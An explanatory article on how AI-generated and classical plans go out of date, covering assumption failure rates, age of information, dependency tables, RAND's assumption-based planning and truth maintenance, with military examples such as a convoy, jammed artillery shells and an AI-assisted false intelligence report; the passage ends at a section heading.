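# AI-Generated Plans and Outdated Data: How Plans Degrade and How Systems Detect It

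## What makes a plan out of date?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes descriptions of the present situation and the situation its user wants, and searches for a series of actions that leads from one to the other. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. That robot, Shakey, got its plans from STRIPS, a 1971 program, and a simplified form of the STRIPS language is still commonly used to write planning problems.

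A planning program works from a description of the world that somebody compiled earlier. If a flood later destroys a bridge, the description still includes it. A plan is out of date when an important assumption behind it is no longer true. People also use "out of date" more loosely for several different faults, and fixing one often doesn't fix another.

### A convoy, step by step

A supply convoy plans to cross a bridge, refuel at a depot on the far side, then drive to a town and deliver its supplies. A planning researcher would describe the situation as a state, which is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as "convoy at base" and "bridge open". The goal is a shorter list, here the single fact "supplies in town", and any state that contains it satisfies the goal. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for it to work, and a set of facts that it adds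 to the state or deletes from it.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | convoy at base; bridge open; satellite navigation working | convoy at depot | convoy at base |
| Refuel | convoy at depot; depot stocked | tanks full | nothing |
| Deliver | convoy at depot; tanks full; road clear; satellite navigation working | convoy in town; supplies in town | convoy at depot; tanks full |

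Applying an action to a state *s* adds some facts and then deletes others, giving a new state *s′* = (*s* ∪ add) \ del. A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions leave behind, and the last state contains the goal. The convoy's plan meets both conditions. Crossing puts the convoy at the depot, where it can refuel, and refuelling fills the tanks for the last leg. Anyone can check three steps by eye, but real problems are far larger. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible ways just to load a container onto a truck somewhere when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

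An assumption is a statement about the world that a plan treats as true without establishing it. Full tanks and an open bridge are both preconditions of the convoy's plan, but only the open bridge is an assumption, because the plan includes a step to fill the tanks and none to open the bridge. Four of the plan's assumptions are load-bearing, which means that the failure of any one would force a significant change in the plan: the bridge is open, the depot is stocked, the road is clear, and the adversary cannot jam satellite navigation on the route by drowning the signal in radio noise. The plan also assumes that someone at the depot will work the pumps, but this assumption is not load-bearing because the drivers could do that themselves.

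The assumption about jamming is harder to check than the others because it concerns what someone else can do. A driver whose receiver works this morning has confirmed the precondition "satellite navigation working" for this morning, but has learned little about whether it will still hold at noon.

Some planners record such gaps as assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Pellier and Fiorino, 2004) describes a program that keeps planning where an ordinary planner would stop because a precondition isn't met. For example, a taxi needs 10 units of fuel to take a passenger from downtown to the park. If it has no fuel, the program still returns the plan (load the passenger, drive, unload) but attaches "has fuel" to the driving step as an assumption, which becomes a goal for another agent to fulfil. The program also distinguishes facts it lacks, such as when no fuel level is on record, from assumptions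 that contradict the record, such as when the taxi has only 5 units and the plan relies on a teammate to make up the shortfall.

The convoy example uses "assumption" more broadly than Pellier and Fiorino do. The planner's database may well list the bridge as open, in which case their program would treat the precondition as satisfied and mark nothing. But the entry is only someone's earlier report, and the plan depends on it as much as it would on a guess.

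Classical planning, the foundational form of the field, cannot represent this problem. Aiello and Georgievski list its simplifications, which include a complete and fully observable initial state and the rule that only planned actions change the state. That rule excludes events such as floods and the actions of adversaries, so a plan that passes the two tests against its initial state will always pass them within the model. Such a plan goes out of date when the world changes and no longer matches the unchanged plan and model.

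Whether a change makes a plan out of date also depends on timing. The convoy needs the bridge open only when it crosses. If engineers close the bridge overnight and reopen it before the trucks arrive, no assumption has failed, and a collapse after the last truck has crossed would not affect the delivery. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) gives a similar example. A traffic jam can make a plan infeasible, but perhaps it should not count if it is on a stretch that the traveller will not reach for several hours, since it may have cleared by then.

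### Four faults that look alike

Suppose the convoy reaches the river and cannot cross. The driver of the lead truck can't tell why the plan listed the bridge as open. An analyst may have mistaken a photograph of a different bridge for this one, so the entry "bridge open" was false from the start. The bridge may have been open on Monday before a flood closed it on Tuesday. Or a patrol may have reported the flood on Tuesday evening, but the report was still in the patrol's own files when the planner ran on Wednesday.

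In September 2026, CNN described a case in which the data were never true. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that a report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

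The military began preparing to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites four CNN sources. Two said armed personnel were planning to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report and found the error only shortly before the planned operation.

The sources are anonymous, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If the account is right, the claim was wrong from the start rather than out of date, so a rule that rejected old intelligence would not have caught it. Someone had to check the manifest or an independent source. The second use of AI probably made that check less likely, because it made the chatbot's mistake look like a document that commanders are used to trusting.

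Stale data were correct when someone recorded them but no longer match the world. Checking again helps in this case. A planner can send a scout to the bridge or query the depot's stock again, and the new answer replaces the old one. There is nothing to gain from questioning the competence of Monday's observer, who made no mistake.

A plan can also be out of date because the correct data exist but have not reached the planner. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found this to be the main obstacle in two case studies of US military planning, which covered ammunition resupply for Army artillery and missile ("fires") units and the scheduling of air sorties. Much of the data that planning software would need is available only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or unit-specific spreadsheets. In the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab,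 Iran, the US military missed a note identifying the target as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As with the previous fault, the planner's copy of the data is stale, but more frequent reconnaissance does not help a planner that never receives the results.

The remaining fault is that a plan still works but is no longer the best one. The convoy's bridge is open and the depot has fuel, but since the plan was made final, engineers have opened a ford upstream that would save two hours. Fritz and McIlraith (2007) study this situation in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*. Noisy sensors, outside events and imperfect models make the observed state differ from the predicted one, so the plan may no longer be optimal. They say the usual practice was to abort and plan again, often unnecessarily.

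Whether the convoy's plan is outdated depends on the goal. If the order was to deliver, the plan is fine because every assumption it depends on still holds. If the order was to deliver as early as possible, the plan also depended on an unwritten assumption that no quicker route existed, which is no longer true. That assumption is hard to monitor. The ford appears in none of the plan's preconditions, so someone could verify every entry in the table above and never learn about it.

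### Age and accuracy

A correct record becomes wrong when something changes the fact it describes. An old record is riskier only because there has been more time for that to happen. Its date is often the only clue to whether it is still correct, but facts change at different rates, and some take decades. A twenty-year-old survey of a river's course is very probably still right. So is an old record of a bridge's weight limit, unless someone has rebuilt the bridge or let it decay. A depot's stock, however, changes every time a convoy fills up, so this morning's count can be wrong by lunch.

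Recent data can be wrong for reasons other than age, as the new report on the Chinese ship was. Its history also shows that a document's date may reveal little, because putting a finding into a standard format creates a new document without a new observation. A date is much more informative if it records when somebody last observed the subject than if it records when somebody last saved the file.

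Data can go stale even before a plan exists. Fritz and McIlraith (2009), in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, note that a plan is built for an assumed initial state, which can change unexpectedly while the planner is still working. Their algorithm identifies which changes matter and updates the existing search where necessary.

The delay is longer when human staffs do the planning. The Joint Air Tasking Cycle, the process by which the US military plans each day's air sorties, has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to CSET. Information from the start of that cycle would be about three days old at take-off. A truck's recorded position may be useless by then, although a runway's would still be accurate.

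### Three kinds of planning system

Some planning systems make a plan's assumptions easier to find than others. A classical planner works from an explicit model, like the convoy's table, that lists every precondition. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) surveys modern robot systems built on this idea. It distinguishes the world state, which is the planner's list of facts, from the belief state, which describes what the system knows when it is unsure. A belief state might be a set of possible world states, or a probability for each, such as a 90% chance that the bridge is open.

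Belief states are much more complex to represent and plan with than a single world state, so systems that produce a fixed sequence of actions don't use them. These systems plan as though one world state were certain, update it after each action, and replan if an observation is unexpected. This is a simple form of execution monitoring, which means comparing the world with what the rest of the plan requires, and it keeps the computation manageable. However, Wertheim and Brafman acknowledge that such a planner ignores uncertainty and so has no reason to seek information. For example, if its state lists a bridge as open, it will not send a scout to check.

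A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a database, and chooses each step based on what it has read so far. The same test of a good plan still applies. *What's the Plan?* (2024), a paper on planning with language models, calls a plan valid if carrying out its actions in order from the initial state leads to a state that satisfies the goal. But the agent may not keep a list of preconditions. The text it works from may instead include a road report from forty steps ago that lists the bridge as open, and a later message that contradicts it.

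Wertheim and Brafman judge these systems to be far less transparent, explainable and controllable than model-based ones. They advocate the model-based approach and decline to predict how language models will develop. They have a point, at least about assumptions, since a user can read a list of preconditions and correct it. They also note that language models are increasingly able to write formal models from ordinary descriptions, which would make the assumptions explicit again.

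Military decision-support systems combine data from many sources and propose options to staff, who decide. CSET credits the best-known American one, the Maven Smart System, with letting a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and argues that similar tools could bring comparable gains in ammunition resupply. Some of the assumptions in these systems are in the data feeds, some are in the software, and some are only in the heads of the staff. An officer looking at a proposed resupply run can see the route and the quantities. The stock figure behind them may come from this morning's count or last week's slide, depending on what the depot sent in, and the officer may have no way to tell which.

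## How quickly does a plan degrade as intelligence and conditions change?

The convoy's plan in the previous section relied on an open bridge, a stocked depot, a clear road and an adversary unable to jam satellite navigation. Any of these could fail while the trucks were still loading. The simplest model of how fast such a plan degrades gives each assumption a constant failure rate, written λᵢ for assumption *i*. An assumption with a rate of 1% a day has roughly a 1% chance of failing on each new day, whether it has already lasted two days or two hundred. The probability that it still holds after *t* days is exp(−λᵢ·t). If the assumptions fail independently of one another, these probabilities multiply, so all of them still hold with probability

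exp(−Σλᵢ·t)

where Σλᵢ is the sum of the rates.

The convoy plan's four assumptions each fail at a rate of 1% a day, which adds up to 4% a day. The plan then has a 76% chance of being intact after a week and a 30% chance after 30 days. A plan with ten such assumptions has a 50% chance after a week and a 5% chance after 30 days. Its assumptions are individually just as safe, but it has more of them, and the failure of any one breaks the plan.

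The 1% figure is only an illustration, and no single rate would suit both a bridge and a depot's stock. How long a plan lasts depends largely on its fastest-failing assumption. If the stock assumption fails at a rate of 20% a day and the other three at 1%, the plan's chance of surviving a week falls to 20%. Making the bridge indestructible would raise that to only 21%, whereas guaranteeing the stock would raise it to 81%.

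### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real failures often share a cause. For example, one storm can flood the bridge and block the road on the same night. In the extreme case, where the convoy's four assumptions always fail together, with a 1% chance each day, the plan has a 93% chance of remaining valid for a week.

| Convoy plan | Intact after 7 days | Intact after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Four assumptions, each failing independently at 1% a day | 76% | 30% |
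| Ten assumptions, each failing independently at 1% a day | 50% | 5% |
| Four assumptions that always fail together, at 1% a day | 93% | 74% |
| Four independent assumptions, one at 20% a day and three at 1% | 20% | 0.1% |

If one cause can break several assumptions, the independent model predicts the first failure too early. It also underestimates the chance that other assumptions have failed too, since the storm that destroyed the bridge may also have destroyed the detour. A planner who learns that one assumption has failed should therefore become more suspicious of the others.

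Failure rates also change over time. The bridge is in more danger during the spring floods than in August. The formula still works if the planner adds up the changing rates day by day, but someone has to estimate those rates, and past averages can mislead. *Iskander*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) analysis of Ukraine's defences against a Russian ballistic missile, warns that an interception percentage suggests every missile faces the same odds, when the data contain sudden breaks and a few large events account for much of the result. An average failure rate for bridges would have the same weakness if it came mostly from one flood that destroyed six of them.

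The model also treats every failure as an accident, like a flood. But an adversary who has watched a plan at work has a reason to attack the assumption it depends on most. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, makes this point by citing Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, who argued that nobody can predict an action's effects with certainty because the opponent reacts to it. Forecasts based on past experience are weakest here because that experience predates the opponent's reaction. Gallitelli also cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that before using a weapon in war, militaries consistently overestimate how well it will work.

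How recently someone checked an assumption of this kind may matter less than how long the adversary has had a reason to break it.

### How fast an adversary adapts

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, so its accuracy depends on the same assumption about jamming as the convoy's route. Its success rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare, according to *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024). Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave this written testimony to a US House subcommittee on 13 March 2024.

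The six-week figure needs care because Patt gave it to Congress second-hand. His footnote credits his Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI.

Ukrainian military research suggests a slower decline. Kyiv Post, relaying the New York Times, describes confidential reports on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. The Sun Journal reports a similar fall, from more than 50% to below 10% over several months, and says the assessment relied on direct visual observation. It also notes that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and observers missed many of the impacts, so the final rate is unclear.

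If accuracy fell exponentially, it halved about every 12 days by Patt's figures and about every 66 days by the Ukrainian figures. The Ukrainian series is the better guide to timing because it comes from recorded firings, although it has little data for the final months. Both accounts could still be roughly right. If jammers reached one front suddenly and the others later, a single battery might lose its accuracy in weeks while the average across the fronts took months to fall.

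The sources agree that the shell worked well until Russian jamming made it far less accurate. Two artillery commanders said that the Ukrainian military stopped using the affected weapons, according to The Japan Times (2024), which also reports the same problem with an American ground-launched glide bomb. A battery needs about two shells for each hit at a 55% hit rate and about 17 at 6%. An ammunition plan from January would therefore have supplied about one-ninth of the shells needed in August, even with the same guns, crews and type of shell.

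How long a capability lasts also depends on how quickly its owner can respond. Patt writes in his statement that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it. He says Ukrainian units whose own programmers can rewrite drone software reach about 50% efficiency, while units that must wait for a company to do it struggle to reach 20%. In the hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives, he says that even a change in a unit's tactics now depends on a software update. By his account, the US military can take months or years to approve new software, which is longer than the two weeks for which a new weapon performs at its peak. A planner in that position could know which assumption had failed and still be unable to fix it in time.

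All these figures describe the war before the spring of 2024. They show that an adversary can make a tested capability unreliable within one campaigning season, but they are too old to use as rates for drones or jammers in 2026.

### Two ways to measure the age of a record

Planners usually have dated records but no failure rate. Communication theorists, who study how to keep a distant receiver informed about something that changes, have two measures for this situation.

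Age of information is the time since the receiver's newest update was generated. If the depot counts its stock every 24 hours and each message takes six hours to arrive, the planner's information is six hours old on arrival. Its age rises to 30 hours just before the next message arrives, then drops back to six. The average is 18 hours. Because age is measured from when the update was generated, forwarding an old message quickly doesn't reset its age.

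In its simplest form, age of incorrect information is the time since the record last matched the world, so it stays at zero while the record is correct. It does not depend on how long ago anyone checked.

An older report can be more accurate than a newer one. At noon on Friday, a convoy planner's last report on the bridge is from 08:00 on Monday, but it is still correct because the bridge has stayed open all week. The last count of the depot's fuel is from 06:00 on Friday, and it is already wrong because another convoy emptied the tanks at 07:00.

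| Record at noon on Friday | Age of information | Age of incorrect information |
|---|---|---|
| "Bridge open" | 100 hours | 0 |
| "Depot stocked" | 6 hours | 5 hours |

A rule that distrusts the oldest record would send a scout to the bridge and let the trucks leave for an empty depot.

The measures also respond differently to events. If the bridge closes on Tuesday and reopens on Wednesday, and the planner receives no message, its age of incorrect information rises for a day and then returns to zero, while its age of information keeps rising. A new report that contains a mistake resets the age of information but leaves the planner no better informed. The report on the Chinese ship's cargo, for example, would have had a very low age of information even though it was wrong.

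Age of incorrect information matters more to the convoy, but the planner cannot measure it without knowing the truth. The planner can instead combine a record's age with a failure rate to estimate the chance that the record is wrong. At 1% a day, the 100-hour-old bridge report has about a 4% chance of being wrong. At 20% a day, the six-hour-old fuel count has about a 5% chance. At those rates, the two records deserve roughly equal suspicion despite the difference in their ages. This estimate requires the date of the original observation, which is often missing by the time a plan exists.

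### How a fact loses its date

In the military, a course of action is a candidate plan that a staff presents to its commander. COA-GPT, an experimental system that Gallitelli uses as his example, was an early attempt to have AI generate several of these at once. Staffs have since used general-purpose language models for real planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan, where he is a planner. The team worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the Maven Smart System, and also tried models from other companies.

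Denzel found that the models made it easy to produce a coherent plan, so staffs could discard weak ideas early and revisit their assumptions more often. But he also found a risk, because a language model will add tasks and detail for as long as anyone asks, and exhaustive plans "harden assumptions". Under the decay model, extra detail can also shorten a plan's life. If it brings the number of assumptions the plan depends on to 40, and each has a 1% chance of failing per day, the plan has a 6% chance of surviving a week.

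A model can only revisit an assumption sensibly if it can tell how old the supporting facts are. One such fact is the number of shells an artillery battery has left. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the CSET report behind the two case studies in the previous section, describes how the US Army handles such counts today. Units send status reports with their stock, consumption and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours, and staff officers manage the information in spreadsheets and slides. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The example below follows this process, but its times are invented, and so is its last step, which adds a language model.

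| Time | What happens | Date the next reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | The crew counts 400 shells | Monday 06:00 |
| Monday 18:00 | The battery sends its status report | Monday 18:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | An officer copies the figure into a spreadsheet | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Another officer puts it on a briefing slide | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Wednesday 08:00 | Planning software imports the slide | Wednesday 08:00 |
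| Wednesday 08:05 | A language model writes a course of action | Wednesday 08:05 |

By Wednesday morning the count is 50 hours old but looks new. At the 20% daily rate from the depot example, it has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A battery in combat would use up its shells quickly, so its count would be out of date even sooner.

The date can disappear in a different way at each step. The status report puts one date on both a count and a forecast, so a later reader may mistake Wednesday's expected stock for a number that somebody counted. A spreadsheet shows when someone last saved the file, even if nobody has updated some of its rows for a week. A slide may replace the number with a word such as "adequate". Import software may record only when the file arrived. Software that feeds long documents to a language model commonly splits them into passages, which can separate the number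 from the heading that gives its date. The model then writes "the battery has 400 shells" in the present tense, in the same paragraph as a fact from five minutes ago. If a commander approves the plan, the order carries the date of the signature.

Separate copies of a document cause a related problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that shared drives should let everyone edit one master document, but that classification rules and poor communications often force staffs to keep separate versions. New information may move a site from the target list to the no-strike list, and an officer with an obsolete copy of either list would not know about the change. They list civilian harm and the killing of friendly troops among the possible results.

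Some facts reach a military staff without a reliable record of how old they are. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) criticises the long publication delays of academic research that the US military funds. Such a study carries its publication date, which may be long after the fieldwork. Krohley also expects automated systems to fill the internet with synthetic articles and images. These would mainly spread false information, but they can also repeat an old claim under a new date. He wants people with direct access to an area to write structured reports for the military's AI systems. Those reports would help staff judge the age of information only if each one stated when its author was there.

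### What faster planning would change

The air tasking cycle, CSET's other case study, shows how much delay a careful process can add even when every date is preserved. Commanders' guidance arrives 72 hours before the day's flying starts. The staff locks the target list 36 hours before flying, finishes the master attack plan at about 24 hours and issues the order at 12. The order covers 24 hours of sorties, so the target list is 36 hours old when flying starts and 60 hours old when it ends.

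Each cycle handles hundreds of targets. If there are 300, and each depends on one assumption that fails at a rate of 1% a day, staff who lock the list 36 hours ahead should expect four to seven targets to be out of date by the time an aircraft reaches them. Locking it 12 hours ahead would reduce that to one to four. The rate is again invented, but the comparison shows the benefit of a shorter cycle.

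Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could deliver one. Matching aircraft and weapons to targets resembles the scheduling that parcel companies do. Software could do it in minutes and work out how a late change affects the rest of the plan. For ammunition, they propose a draft order that updates continuously as units fire and resupply. Direct data feeds would remove most of the copying in the table above, which is probably the strongest argument for their proposal. Neither system exists yet, although some parts may be in development.

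A faster process still needs newer data. If one battery's radio fails, a draft order that refreshes every minute will keep showing that battery's last reported count alongside current figures. The paper itself warns that staff may do less checking because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", and that tools to detect AI failures automatically mostly don't exist yet.

Commanders also cannot rely on results to show which plans used old data. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that operators cannot know in advance whether an AI-generated course of action will work. The outcome may not show whether the plan was sound either, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have worked by coincidence. He describes three layers of data in a command system: foundational data for strategic baselines,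 contextual data for understanding an operation, and situational data from tactical sensors. A course of action can draw on all three layers, which age at very different speeds, but show only one date for all of them.

### Old facts from training

A plan can also contain outdated facts from the language model's training. The model is trained on text from before a certain date, called the training cutoff, and what it learned stays the same until its developers train it further. If the documents in its prompt don't cover some point, the model may fill the gap from its training. The finished plan usually doesn't show which facts came from this morning's report and which came from text that is years old.

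These facts are older than the model's cutoff suggests, because people write about events after they happen and some of the most useful information stays secret for a long time. In April 2023, Kyiv Post published an analysis suggesting that the Excalibur shell could land within four metres of its target. The shell's hit rate was already falling, but the confidential Ukrainian reports only became public in May 2024, nine months after the period they covered. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 could have learned from the analysis but not from the reports. Anyone who asked it to plan an artillery mission in late 2024 might have received an accuracy figure nearly two years out of date, even though the model's cutoff was only one year old.

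Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained to find tanks in winter or European scenes that then has to find them in a desert. They add that such tools can report a wrong answer with high confidence, so users can't reliably tell from a confidence score that conditions no longer match the training data.

Giving a language model current documents helps with the facts those documents contain. A planner who knows that a bridge may have closed can add this morning's road report to the prompt. But the model is most likely to rely on its training for facts that nobody thought to supply, such as how accurate a shell is or how far a jammer reaches. An adversary may have changed those facts since the model was trained.

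## How can a planner record what its plan depends on?

A planner can only watch for changes in facts that it has linked to its plan. Suppose word arrives at 12:30 on Friday that another convoy emptied the depot's tanks at 07:00. The plan lists three actions (cross the bridge, refuel, deliver) but doesn't include that morning's fuel count. Unless someone has recorded that refuelling depends on that count, the planner has no link from this news to the plan, and the trucks leave at 14:00 as planned.

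A dependency table records these connections. The one below is for a convoy that will cross the bridge at 15:00, refuel at 15:30 and reach the town at 18:00.

| Assumption | Source | Observed | Expires | Steps that depend on it | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | Patrol report | Monday 08:00 | Saturday 11:00 | Cross | River gauge upstream passes the flood mark |
| Depot stocked | Depot's fuel count | Friday 06:00 | Friday 12:00 | Refuel | Another unit books fuel at the depot |
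| Road clear | Drone footage | Thursday 16:00 | Tuesday 19:00 | Deliver | Drivers in the area report a roadblock |
| Adversary cannot jam satellite navigation on the route | Signals survey | Thursday 20:00 | Friday 20:00 | Cross; Deliver | Nearby drone crews lose their satellite signal |

Three of the expiry times are calculated from the invented failure rates in the previous section. A record expires when its chance of being wrong reaches 5%, which takes about 123 hours at 1% a day (the bridge and the road) and about six hours at 20% a day (the depot). The expiry time for jamming is a judgement, because it depends on what an adversary does. The 5% limit applies to each record separately, so if all four were just inside it and their errors were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was wrong.

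Even before the message arrives, the table reveals a problem. The fuel count expires at noon and the trucks need the fuel at 15:30.

### What a planning program can fill in

A classical planner can work out which steps depend on which facts. Many planners do this with causal links, which connect each precondition of a step to its source, either an earlier step or the initial state. The convoy's three actions have nine preconditions in total, so the plan has nine causal links. Two start from crossing, one from refuelling, and six from the initial state. Those six links involve only five facts, because two steps need satellite navigation. One fact is the convoy's own position at base, which the drivers can see for themselves, and the other four are the rows of the table.

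Causal links also protect a plan when someone edits it. If an officer adds a step after the refuelling stop that lends fuel to another unit, "tanks full" will no longer be true at the delivery step, which requires it. The planner can detect the broken link and reject the change.

Some planners also use this information to choose between plans. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a program that shows which facts each plan relies on and ranks plans by their number of assumptions, then by length. This favours plans with fewer ways to fail, but the count is a crude measure of risk because some assumptions fail much more often than others.

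The source column matters more when a language model does the planning. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two ways for a model to plan when it lacks some facts. A conservative agent relies only on what the problem description states or what it has observed, so it usually plans towards an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room. An aggressive agent fills every gap with an assumed value, plans all the way to the final goal and replans only when an action is rejected. The conservative agent would drive the convoy to the river and look, while the aggressive one would plan the whole route over a bridge it assumed was open. Either agent may write its beliefs into a formal problem file for a classical planner to solve. In that file, a guessed "bridge open" looks the same as a reported one unless the file also records where each fact came from.

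### What the staff have to find

A planning program can list only the preconditions in its model, so staff must supply any other assumptions. *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's keystone document on planning, describes an assumption as something planners suppose to be true because they lack the facts. A valid assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The last condition stops staff from assuming a difficulty away because it is convenient. Planners should try to confirm each assumption, and if it proves false, replace it and adjust the plan. Joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander makes the final judgement.

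This definition can let stale data go unchecked. If a patrol has reported the bridge open, a staff may enter that as a fact, and then nobody is assigned to confirm it. A method from RAND, an American research institute, uses a broader definition. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, however well established it seems. One of their examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks". They call this a judgement, even though it sounds like a fact, because somebody measured it indirectly.

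RAND's method shares its name with Pellier and Fiorino's planning program but is for human planners. It takes an existing plan through five steps:

1. Identify the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts, which are events that clearly indicate that an assumption is weakening.
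4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out as the planners want.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar and colleagues developed the method for long-range US Army planning, where the assumptions were much harder to find than the convoy's. They read a draft of the Army's future operating concept, interviewed its developers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight unstated. To find unstated assumptions, the researchers advise looking at each choice in a plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be right. For example, a plan that stresses attack over defence probably assumes something about the enemy.

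For the second step, the researchers needed ideas about what might change over the next 25 to 30 years. They told a panel of Army officers and RAND analysts to imagine having slept for 30 years. Each panelist could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. Sixteen people started the exercise and 14 finished. One of the panel's questions was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons technology, and the researchers paired it with the unstated assumption that American long-range weapons would work.

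A good signpost must be hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering a costly gas platform in the North Atlantic. The case for building it depended on the assumption that gas prices would stay high, but cheap Soviet gas could push prices down if Soviet relations with Europe improved. Shell's planners identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and one of his future advisers. When Gorbachev brought that adviser to Moscow in 1985, the planners had a specific event to react to.

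In a later book with the same title, Dewar (2002) uses the example of an unreliable car to explain the difference between shaping and hedging. Taking the car to a garage before an important dinner is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. The convoy's planner could shape the depot assumption by asking the depot to reserve fuel, or hedge against its failure by bringing a fuel truck.

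Dewar also warns that a plan's response to one risk can introduce new assumptions. A loaded fuel truck may be heavier than anything else in the convoy, so the plan would now also depend on the bridge's weight limit. The planner should add a row for that assumption.

There is little evidence that the method works, and what exists comes from its developers. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs in parallel, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For example, in late 2000 a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming, and its head of planning was surprised when the researchers pointed this out. The market fell before the company had finished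 thinking through a downturn, so it is unclear whether finding the assumption helped.

### Withdrawing a belief

When a row in the table fails, the planner must also find everything that relied on it. In 1979, Doyle built a program for this called a truth maintenance system. It stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs that support it. If a belief loses its last justification, the system marks it as no longer held and then checks the beliefs that depended on it.

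At noon on Friday, the depot's fuel count expires. It was the only justification for "depot stocked", so the system withdraws that belief. It doesn't conclude that the depot is empty, because it has no evidence for that. The system then withdraws the belief that refuelling will fill the tanks, and after it the belief that supplies will reach the town at 18:00. An officer at headquarters had used that arrival time to conclude that Saturday's airdrop was unnecessary, so the system withdraws this conclusion too. "Bridge open" and "road clear" are unaffected. The message that arrives at 12:30 gives the system evidence that the tanks are empty.

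If the convoy had brought its own fuel truck, "tanks full" would have had a second justification. The withdrawal would have stopped before reaching that belief, so the system would have kept it, the arrival time and the decision about the airdrop.

De Kleer's 1986 version, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels each conclusion with every set of assumptions that would support it. For "supplies in town", one set contains the bridge, the depot, the road and satellite navigation. Another replaces the depot with the fuel truck. When the depot fails, the system discards every set that includes it and immediately finds that the set with the fuel truck still works. The labels make alternatives easy to compare, but the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption. Four assumptions allow 16 sets and 40 allow about a trillion, although a real system would store only a small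 fraction of them.

Copied information can cause either system to keep a discredited belief. In the previous section, a battery's count of 400 shells passed through a status report, a spreadsheet and a slide. If the software treats these as three separate justifications, discrediting the original count still leaves two, so it keeps the belief. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents withdraw the right actions, treats a copy as discredited when its original is. Software can apply that rule only if the source column names the original count rather than the slide.

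Several research groups are now applying truth maintenance to the memories of language-model agents. These memories are mostly sentences, with no recorded links between them. In *PACMI* (2026), a language model infers how new evidence relates to older memories, within fixed rules. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract justifications from dialogue, but the model is given only part of the memory store, so it could miss a reason recorded elsewhere. If a link is missed, the agent keeps the belief even after it has lost its support.

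Too many links would make the system discard beliefs that are still sound. To avoid this, *TRACE* (2026) uses a scanner to propose many pairs of statements that might conflict and a verifier to check each pair against the original observations. For instance, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel itinerary.

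Recording dependencies during reasoning is probably safer than reconstructing them later. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for physics calculations, keeps a ledger in which each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. Anyone can trace a result back to its assumptions if the agent listed them all. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends also keeping a list of unresolved checks from earlier revisions. For example, if the convoy's planner radioed the depot and got no answer, that check should stay on the list.

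### When it was true and when someone recorded it

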